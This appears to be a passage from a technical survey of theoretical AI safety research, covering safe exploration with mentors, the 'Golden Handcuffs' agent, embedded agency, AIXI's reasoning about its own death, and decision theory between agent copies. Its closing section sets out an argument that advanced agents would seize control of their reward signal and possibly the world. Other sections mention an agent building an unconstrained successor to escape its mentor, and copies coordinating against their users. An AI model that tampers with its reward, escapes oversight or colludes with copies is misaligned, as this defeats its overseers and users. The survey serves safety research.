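The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose the robot often finds itself beside the stairwell and could drive along the edge, but does so only three times. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the fourth pass along the edge, and from then on give the maximum reward forever. The robot's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same in both. In the second one, it could get a value of 1 every time it is beside the stairwell, but it keeps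 getting less. The gap never closes, so the robot isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the starting assumption. It must therefore drive along the edge infinitely often. An induction extends the argument to plans of many steps.

If each pass has at least a 1% risk of a fall, the chance of surviving 500 passes is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

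The argument requires the agent's guarantee to cover every computable environment, including one that gives a huge reward for a fourth pass along the edge. If a designer could rule out such environments in advance, the theorem would not apply. The proof also assumes that the agent's value in the real environment does not approach the maximum, which Cohen and colleagues call the "No Heaven" assumption. An agent already sure of near-maximal rewards forever would have nothing to gain from another pass. But the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time try everything even without this assumption. Finally, a recognisable situation must keep recurring in which some computable plan has at least a fixed chance of causing the event. For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, such as BayesExp, the situation must recur in a fraction of all steps that does not shrink to zero.

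The theorem concerns the limit of infinite time and doesn't say when the disaster will happen, so a robot might wear out first. It also doesn't apply to AIXI, which can stop exploring forever. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that can always take a safe reward of 1/2. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it always gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, it becomes 99% sure that the action will always give 0. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent takes the safe reward forever, even if the second action would have started giving 1 at step 200.

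Cohen and colleagues think this behaviour is reasonable. As a child, one of them wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal. But AIXI's caution depends on its prior, and a bad prior could just as easily lead it into the stairwell.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

An agent can do better if someone else already knows which actions are safe. In several proposals, a mentor, either a person or a trusted program, can choose actions for the agent. The agent then learns about the world without trying dangerous actions itself. Its designers aim for it to perform at least as well as the mentor, rather than as well as possible.

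Cohen and colleagues designed such an agent, called Mentee. It has beliefs about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and is more likely to defer to the mentor when it expects to learn more by doing so. Its prior contains finite uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid with permanent traps, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more than both the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

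However, Mentee is safe only when it explores. Most of the time it follows the plan it believes is best, and if its beliefs about an unfamiliar situation are wrong, that plan may still destroy it.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed this risk by making the agent plan for the worst case. Their agent ranks its world models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It values each plan by its lowest expected return under any of these models. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the mentor's expected return. The mentor takes over if this return exceeds the agent's best worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0.

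This agent also matches the mentor in the limit and asks for help less and less often. If an event has never happened, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not be the first to cause it. The reason is that some world model agrees with the real environment until the event occurs and then gives a reward of 0 forever. As with the dogmatic prior, experience can't lower the odds of this model relative to the true one. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always includes this model among those it considers, so any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore picks another plan or calls the mentor. The model is useful here, unlike in AIXI's case, because the mentor can still explore.

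The designers don't have to know what the event is, so the protection covers failures they never thought of. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 1/2, and the agent learns to choose the higher reward more than half the time.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, found a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. Their agent is a version of AIXI that maximises ordinary expected value. The real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designer chooses. As the agent collects ordinary rewards, it comes to expect more of them in familiar situations, but it can't rule out $-L$ in new ones.

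Suppose $L = 100$, and the agent compares a familiar plan worth 0.9 with a new plan that it expects to give a reward of 1, apart from a 1% risk of getting $-L$ forever. The new plan is worth

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

so the agent keeps to the familiar plan. If the worst reward it could imagine were 0, the new plan would be worth 0.99 and the agent would choose it. The name "Golden Handcuffs" refers to this position, in which the agent already gets nearly the highest reward it can imagine and has little to gain from a change but much to lose.

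Two triggers give control to a mentor:

- The safety trigger applies whenever the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less. With $L = 100$, a 2% risk of $-L$ is enough, because even if every other outcome gives 1, the plan is worth −1.02. A mentor then chooses the next action, and the agent checks again.
- The random trigger applies with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The agent picks one of its mentors at random, and that mentor acts for $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

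The random trigger lets the agent learn from strategies it would never try under its own policy. The mentor has to keep control for a while because a good strategy may take time to yield reward, so the periods of mentor control get longer over the agent's lifetime.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a performance guarantee by comparing the agent at each step with the best of its mentors $\tau$, leaving out any that it picks too rarely:

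$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_{\tau} V^{\tau}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\text{GH}}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\Big)^2\right] \le \text{constant} \times T^{2/3}\log T$$

Here $V^{\text{GH}}_\mu$ is the agent's value in the true environment $\mu$, and the gap counts as zero when the agent does better than the mentors. Since $T^{2/3}\log T$ grows more slowly than $T$, the average squared gap goes to zero. The share of steps on which mentors act also goes to zero, and the expected number of times the safety trigger applies is finite.

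The mentors' share of the actions can shrink slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a mentor who takes over at the millionth step acts for about 230 steps, and the agent then acts for about 100 steps before the next random takeover. By these formulas, mentors still choose about 70% of the actions then, and about a quarter around the billionth step. The constant in the bound is also large. With $L = 100$, one mentor and an environment whose program is 1,000 bits long, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss until after $10^{22}$ steps. The agent may learn much sooner than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

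The safety guarantee concerns events that a short program can recognise. Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that can decide from the history whether event $E$ has just occurred. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on neither the event nor $L$, then the agent's own policy never causes $E$ before a mentor has done so. The reason is that a program can use the first occurrence of $E$ as a signal to switch every later reward to $-L$. If $E$ has a short description, so does this program, and AIXI's prior gives it substantial weight. No past reward counts against it, because the signal has never come. Any plan that would cause $E$ therefore has a very low value.

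The same mechanism protects against new and unintended ways of obtaining reward. If a simple event of this kind happens for the first time despite this protection, the agent immediately hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down.

Each extra bit in the description of $E$ doubles the required $L$. If the program and the constant total 50 bits, about as much as six characters of text, $L$ must be about $10^{15}$. But the number of steps before the performance bound becomes informative grows roughly as the sixth power of $L$. The two theorems are compatible, but no single value of $L$ seems to make both useful in practice. Tighter proofs might narrow the gap.

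Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one has a proven rate of learning and can use several mentors. Its safety condition also doesn't depend on the true environment's complexity. For the earlier agent, a complex environment starts with a tiny prior probability, so $\beta$ has to be extremely close to 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control would reduce this problem by raising the true environment's probability.

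### Asking for help without a universal prior

An agent can also decide when to ask for help without Bayesian beliefs. The agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) never sees rewards and learns only from the mentor's answers. It tries to maximise the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A risk of 0.1% per step leaves only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, so a low average risk is not enough, and the total risk has to go to zero.

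They found that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help on a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a standard algorithm could learn without danger present. The proof also assumes "local generalization", which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the mentor's own choice there. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably also applies to a 3.1 mm spot. The agent takes the action proposed by a standard learning algorithm if the mentor has taken that action in a similar enough situation, and asks for help otherwise.

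Plaut and colleagues later extended this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in MDPs with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor that acts separately from the same starting point, so every reward the mentor gets behind the right door counts against an agent behind the wrong one. The Golden Handcuffs bound is weaker because it compares the two only from wherever the agent has ended up.

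For situations described by $n$ numbers, both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten numbers and a million steps, this comes to over 500,000 questions, ignoring constants. The agent must also observe the full state and measure similarity perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still an unsolved problem. They also describe a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy for finitely many states and hypotheses. In that setting, the agent can eventually do as well as the best policy if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

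An agent without a mentor may still have the option of doing nothing. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that can either abstain, for a guaranteed reward of 0, or act, for a reward of at most 1 and a potentially unlimited loss. A cautious agent can achieve sublinear regret if its inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, but no agent can if every input is far from anything it has seen, because it has no safe way to learn when acting is better than abstaining. Abstaining also has to be safe, which it wouldn't be for a car in the middle of a motorway.

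### Where the protection ends

The Golden Handcuffs agent is incomputable. Restricting the prior to events that a program can recognise quickly would make it computable but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope designers could adapt neural networks to approximate it, but they report no experiments, and their proofs don't show that an approximation would keep the guarantees.

The mentors must also be safe whenever they take over, including in situations the agent has created. A surgeon who would never endanger a patient in her own operations may have no safe option left when she takes over halfway through someone else's.

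Much of what people mean by harm has no short description. A short program that reads the robot's position may be enough to detect that a robot has entered a stairwell. A program that detects when a person has been deceived, or when a company has become dependent on a system it can't control, would be far longer, and the required $L$ grows exponentially with the program's length. The agent also avoids simple new events whether they are harmful or not. If an outcome is easy to describe and no mentor can achieve it, the agent won't achieve it either, which limits the value of an agent meant to surpass people. Methods that keep a trained policy close to human behaviour have a similar limitation.

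Ebtekar and Cohen also point out that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor could then take control of the original agent but might be unable to stop the successor.

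## Agents that are part of the world they model

The agents described so far are separate from their environments. They send in actions and receive percepts, and nothing in the environment can change the rule they use to choose actions. A real warehouse robot, however, is an object in the warehouse. A forklift can crush it, an engineer can rewrite its program, and other robots can learn how it behaves. Researchers call such a system an embedded agent.

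*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game, which he affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her decisions are events in it. AIXI resembles Alexei, but a theory of embedded agents would have to describe agents like Emmy.

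Emmy can't hold a complete model of her world, because it would have to include a model of Emmy as large as she is. Even a small model may be impossible to get right if the world changes in response to it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a map of an unfinished road whose builders look at the map and then build the road somewhere else, so that no map of it can be correct.

Other agents can also predict Emmy. In another of their examples, Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob still thinks high and low are equally likely. But if Alice always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Showing low cards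 costs her an average of 50 cents a game, compared with 25 cents for never showing her card. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the rule that looked best before the agent saw its card. This requires the agent to foresee every possible situation, which Emmy can't do.

### Knowing one's own choice

An embedded agent can learn facts about itself, including what it is about to do, which makes it hard to compare options. Suppose an agent knows its own program and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x$, and if I take the $10 I get $y$". It takes the $5 if it finds one in which $x$ is greater than $y$, and otherwise takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant show that this agent always takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

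Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If a proof of P existed, the agent would find it and take the $5. Both halves of P would then be true, the second because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem of 1955, a system that can prove this can also prove P. So the proof exists, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

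Working with probabilities doesn't remove the problem. An agent that is certain it won't take the $10 can't calculate what would probably happen if it did, because the calculation divides by zero. A little doubt makes the division possible, but the answer may still be absurd. Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent that would take an unusual path only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the warehouse robot knows that the short corridor is dry, and so worth 0.9 to a working robot. It also knows that it always takes the long corridor, worth 0.65, unless a cosmic ray hits it, which makes it turn into the short corridor and drop the parcel. If it values the short corridor by what happens when it goes there, it gets 0, so it keeps taking the long one.

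Occasional random actions correct this kind of error, as long as the agent can't predict when it will take them. But they reveal only what happens when the agent departs from its usual behavior. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an applicant for a job as a security guard faces an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A random theft might succeed because nobody could have predicted it, but an applicant with a policy of stealing would be turned down because the interviewer could see that policy in the code.

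### Why AIXI is not among its own hypotheses

AIXI avoids these puzzles by treating its actions as inputs from outside the world, but this leaves AIXI outside the world it models. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes an environment that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that when two AIXIs meet, they therefore lack a "grain of truth", meaning that neither has the other among its hypotheses, and they are not guaranteed to learn to predict each other.

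Adding the missing agent to the hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. If one agent adds the other's policy to its hypotheses, its beliefs change, and its best policy may change too. The other agent then has to add this new policy, which may change its own best policy in turn. To stop the regress, the agents need a set of hypotheses that already contains the best policies of agents who use that set.

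Some guarantees for a Bayesian predictor hold even without a grain of truth, that is, when all of its hypotheses are false. Demski and Garrabrant note that the predictor never does much worse than any one of its hypotheses. If a hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/1,000, the predictor's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most about 10 bits. But the predictor's posterior may swing back and forth forever, and its beliefs about hidden causes may stay wrong. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses.

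### How AIXI reasons about its own death

AIXI has no model of its hardware, but its mathematics leaves room for its death. Some programs in its mixture stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

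$$L_\nu(h_{<t}a_t) = 1 - \sum_{e_t} \nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats the end of percepts exactly like a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever. An agent that knows its environment therefore avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and it can expect some positive reward by surviving. If all rewards are negative, for example because the designer subtracted 1 from each, the agent is suicidal. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a tripwire, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk and would need a fairly safe way to destroy itself.

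An agent that has to learn about its environment reaches a stranger result. Every risky environment $\mu$ has a safe twin $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, which produces the same percepts in the same proportions but never stops. The two are related by

$$\frac{\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\mu_{\text{norm}}(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)} = 1 - L_\mu(h_{<t}a_t)$$

Each time the agent survives a risk, its odds therefore shift towards the safe twin. Suppose each pass along the edge of the stairwell has a 10% chance of destroying the robot. About one robot in 200 survives 50 passes, and each survivor has multiplied its odds in favour of the safe twin by about 194. Only the robot's own destruction would be evidence against the safe twin, and the robot can't learn from that. Seeing other robots fall wouldn't change these odds either, because both hypotheses predict those falls equally well.

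Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk along the path it actually takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk. With a constant 10% risk, the robot would almost certainly be gone long before it reached that limit, so the gradual fall in the estimate matters more than the limit. The estimate falls only if the agent takes the risk. An agent that always stays away from a cliff gets no evidence about what would happen if it jumped, and may go on believing that the jump would kill it. AIXI therefore becomes less cautious about a danger by surviving it, which is a bad combination with the forced exploration described in the previous section.

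This model of death covers an agent that works perfectly until it stops, but not a robot that keeps running after someone has altered its program. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a more radical model, in which the agent is just a collection of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the world, so the world can overwrite it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) accept that this model seems to include every problem of embedded agents, but they doubt its usefulness as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Demski and Garrabrant object that the model defines intelligence from the viewpoint of a designer looking at the world from outside.

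### Predicting actions and percepts together

An obvious way to put AIXI into its own world is to have each hypothesis predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that it would fail.

Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment, in which the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns to expect this echo whatever actions it takes. But they prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predicted probability of the echo does not converge to 1.

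The difficulty is that actions now count as evidence. Suppose an agent starts with two equally likely hypotheses. Under A, its actions are coin flips and the environment always echoes them. Under B, its action is always 1 and the environment echoes it 60% of the time. The agent outputs 1 ten times and gets 1 back each time. Each exchange had probability 0.5 under A and 0.6 under B, so the odds are now about 6 to 1 in favour of B, although B is wrong about the environment. An agent that updated only on percepts would favour A by about 165 to 1.

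In this small example, adding a third hypothesis, that the action is always 1 and the environment always echoes it, would prevent joint AIXI's failure. The full mixture contains such a hypothesis for every pattern of actions that a program can produce. No program can therefore compute the sequence that makes joint AIXI fail, and the proof lets an adversary choose that sequence. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI's own policy would ever produce such a sequence, so they have shown only that a guarantee is missing, not that the agent would behave badly.

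They also show that if joint AIXI rescales its predictions so that the probabilities of the next symbol always add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, even when an adversary chooses the actions. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. Rescaling has a drawback under the model of death above. It is the same operation that turns a risky environment into its safe twin, so an agent that uses it assigns zero probability to its percepts ending.

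### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI is still more powerful than anything in its own hypotheses. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed how to make an agent and its hypotheses equally powerful by giving both access to a reflective oracle. A program can query this imaginary device to learn whether another program, which may consult the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than some number $q$.

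Such questions can lead to paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite of what the oracle answers. Either fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering "yes" at random half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and the definition allows either answer in such borderline cases. Similarly, in game theory, two rock-paper-scissors players who try to outguess each other have no stable choice until they choose at random.

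Programs with access to a reflective oracle can simulate an AIXI that uses the same oracle, so that AIXI's hypotheses include worlds that contain such an AIXI. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Because it answers some questions randomly, it can't be used to decide whether an arbitrary program halts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* describes limit-computable strategies that approach an approximate Nash equilibrium even if the players don't know at first which game they are playing. The paper also gives Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own future choices, consistent beliefs about its own policy.

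Wyeth and Hutter regard this version of AIXI as an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embedded agents. They think its main weakness is that it still assumes unlimited computation, which also makes it unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself. Meulemans and colleagues add that all the agents must consult the same oracle, so their predictions of one another agree because of a calculation made in advance. Robots from two rival companies, for example, would not share an oracle.

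*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* presents the grain of truth problem as solved. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, still call it open, because they want a general and natural class of strategies that contains its own learner. The oracle construction shows that beliefs of the required kind can exist, but it doesn't provide a learner that anyone could run.

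### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Even with the oracle, an agent still has to decide what its own choice tells it about others. The standard test case is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. Each knows that the other runs the same program. They choose at the same time, without communicating, and each cares only about its own reward. Meulemans and colleagues use these payoffs, with the agent's own reward first:

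| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it causes. The agent's choice does not affect the copy, so the copy cooperates with the same probability $p$ whatever the agent does. Cooperating is worth $2p$ and defecting is worth $3p + (1-p) = 1 + 2p$. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of $p$, so the agent and its copy both defect and get 1 each.

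Evidential decision theory rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The agent gets 2 if it cooperates, because its copy does too, and 1 if they both defect, so it should cooperate. The argument can also apply to inexact copies. If the two choices match with probability $m$, cooperating is worth $2m$ and defecting is worth $3 - 2m$, so cooperating is better if $m$ is above 3/4.

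The two theories also disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an agent that takes only the opaque box expects $990,000 and one that takes both expects $11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both anyway, because the money is already in place and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

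Meulemans and colleagues argue that causal reasoning suits an agent that is separate from its environment. An embedded agent's deliberation is itself a process in the world, and the agent predicts less accurately if it ignores the evidence its deliberation gives about similar processes. But treating its choice as evidence misled the robot that avoided the short corridor. Damage had caused its rare trips there and had also made them go badly. With causal reasoning, it would have taken the better route. An evidential agent therefore needs accurate beliefs about why its choices and their results are correlated.

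### Agents that predict themselves

The framework of Meulemans and colleagues gives an agent such beliefs by widening its hypotheses from environments to universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives the probabilities of the agent's own actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates once when it acts and again when it sees the result:

$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}a_t) \propto w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})\,\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})$$

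$$w(\lambda \mid h_{1:t}) \propto w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}a_t)\,\lambda(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

The first update resembles the one that caused self-delusion in the prize-and-frog example, where an imitator mistook its own choice of box for an expert's. An embedded agent, by contrast, updates hypotheses about its own policy. If it assigns positive prior probability to the true universe, which includes the agent, its predictions of both its actions and its percepts converge on the truth.

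Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment. In a universe, these beliefs can be linked, so the agent's own action may change what it expects other agents to do. A prior that gives simpler universes more weight creates such links by itself, because a universe with two agents of the same design has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

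Meulemans and colleagues show how this can lead to cooperation. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each gives that hypothesis a prior probability $\alpha$, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same set. Let $m_k$ be the prior probability that a policy from this set defects in each of the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that also defects. The agents defect until the first $k$ at which

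$$\alpha > \frac{m_k}{1+m_k}$$

and cooperate from then on. At that point, each thinks it more likely than not that it is playing against a copy. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, they need $m_k$ to fall below 1/9. Oddly, a run of identical defections is what persuades them to cooperate. But if policies that always defect against a defector have a total prior probability of 0.2, $m_k$ never falls that low, and the agents defect forever.

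The outcome therefore depends on the prior, as it did for AIXI, and treating actions as evidence can make a bad prior worse. A dogmatic AIXI believes that departing from its usual policy causes disaster, while an embedded agent can believe that merely choosing to depart would show that it lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, there are beliefs of this kind that make the policy look best and that the agent's experience never contradicts.

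They expect similarity between agents to matter in practice, because companies are deploying many AI agents built on the same underlying models. Such agents might coordinate with little communication, which could help their users but could also help the agents work toward something their users don't want.

Language models resemble these agents in predicting both actions and observations, because they are trained on text that contains both. But the convergence theorems require a grain of truth, which Meulemans and colleagues guarantee with either reflective oracles or their own construction, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that can query it. The resulting agents are incomputable. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical approximation to lose the grain of truth, and they don't know whether performance would then decline gradually or collapse.

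### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and collaborators have developed since 2020, assumes that no agent can list the true environment among its hypotheses, so it allows hypotheses to be incomplete. In the simplest version, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions to which the agent assigns no probabilities. The agent scores each action by its lowest expected reward across the set and takes the action with the highest score.

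This helps in the damp corridor, where six trips in ten succeed and both of the Bayesian robot's hypotheses are false. Suppose the robot instead has one hypothesis that the chance of success is at least 0.8 on every trip, and another that it is between 0.2 and 0.7, perhaps changing from trip to trip. The second is true of the damp floor without describing it exactly. Under that hypothesis, the short corridor is worth 0.2 in the worst case and the long one 0.65, so the robot should take the long one.

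Kosoy and Pathak define the learner's regret by comparison with this worst-case value. If $h^*$ is the true hypothesis and $h^*(x)$ is the set of distributions it allows after action $x$, then

$$V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \qquad\qquad R_T = T V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that regret can grow roughly as the square root of $T$ for a large class of such problems.

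The robot's guarantee depends on how precise its hypothesis is. If the short corridor's probability of success is always 0.70, the corridor is worth 0.70, but the robot is still guaranteed only 0.65. A narrower true hypothesis, such as "between 0.68 and 0.75", would raise the guarantee to 0.68. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) explains that an agent with low regret on all its hypotheses earns at least about as much as the highest amount that any true one guarantees. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees nothing from the short corridor.

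*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. When the agent learns that some possible histories did not happen, it discards them but keeps their expected value as a constant in its calculations, which a Bayesian agent would not do. Keeping this value makes the agent's later choices agree with the plan it would have made at the start. Where each hypothesis contains a single distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule. The agent had lower worst-case regret than standard reinforcement learners in a test with uncertainty of this kind, and it took only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

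Computation also limits this approach. Kosoy and Pathak found a learner whose regret still grows roughly as the square root of $T$ and which runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It works when rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome. They also showed that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case of them in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

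### Reasoning with limited computation

Most of the other repairs ignore the time and computation that thinking takes. Suppose the warehouse robot has a perfect map and must make 20 stops. The map determines the shortest route, but there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, and the robot may not be able to find the best one in time. It is then uncertain about what follows from its own beliefs, which Demski and Garrabrant call logical uncertainty. Bayesian theory cannot represent this, because an ideal Bayesian gives probability 1 to everything its beliefs imply.

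Treating mathematical facts as ordinary evidence doesn't work well. No computable set of probabilities can agree with every consequence of a rich mathematical theory, so an agent that starts with computable probabilities and updates on each new proof has no correct hypothesis to converge on. Demski and Garrabrant report that its beliefs can swing wildly as the proofs accumulate. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and co-authors introduced in 2016, requires only that nobody can exploit the agent's beliefs with bets based on quickly computable facts. Demski and Garrabrant describe it as an early attempt.

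The same limit affects an agent that wants to improve itself. If it could work out everything an upgraded version would do, it would hardly need the upgrade, so it has to trust a successor that it can't fully predict. Löb's theorem again leads to inconsistency if the agent trusts its future self because it trusts its own proofs, but an agent that trusts its future self without a reason may put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later. The formal results that avoid both problems cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that stop once they reach a good enough outcome. Meulemans and colleagues also leave open how an agent could safely change its own goals or decision procedure, so their framework doesn't protect against the unsafe successor that a Golden Handcuffs agent might build.

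## Learning the goal from a reward signal

In the models so far, reward is a number that arrives with each percept. In a real warehouse, some device has to measure the robot's work and send the reward. Suppose a camera points at the shelf in the loading bay, and a program turns each time-stamped picture into a reward of 1 for a prompt parcel, 0.65 for a late one and 0 for an empty shelf. The owner wants parcels on the shelf, but the robot receives only the rewards and has to work out what produces them.

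At least two hypotheses fit the agent's experience. The reward may depend on what is on the shelf (the parcel hypothesis) or on what the camera sees (the camera hypothesis). While nothing comes between the camera and the shelf, both hypotheses predict the same reward on every trip, so even a thousand deliveries don't change the odds between them.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would notice that its reward could depend on either how well it does the task or the signal itself, experiment to find out which, and end up controlling the signal instead of doing the task. Michael Cohen explained the argument in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, with an imaginary "magic box" whose screen always correctly displays how good the world is,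 as a number from 0 to 1. The box removes the difficulty of deciding what to reward, but the agent still gets the number through a camera and a program that reads digits, so it can't tell whether its reward follows the number on the screen or the number the camera sees. Because the problem remains even with a perfect measure of how good the world is, Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that a more careful designer could avoid it.

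### Six premises

In the interview Cohen gives six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. Cohen thinks high performance on some tasks requires this. An agent that gets fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to guess early on what earns points.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
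3. The agent does not start out considering the parcel hypothesis far more plausible than the camera hypothesis.
4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses costs little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some course of action would probably let it take over the world, and a sufficiently advanced agent would probably find it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest it is possible to win.

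The first four assumptions lead to the experiment, and the last two make its result catastrophic. Cohen treats them as likely defaults, not certainties, and says he has designed an agent that doesn't plan in the way he assumes. He also thinks the assumption about plausibility fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that evaluates chess games and that somebody could tamper with. But an agent that already needs a detailed model of cameras and computers for its work can add the camera hypothesis with little extra complexity.

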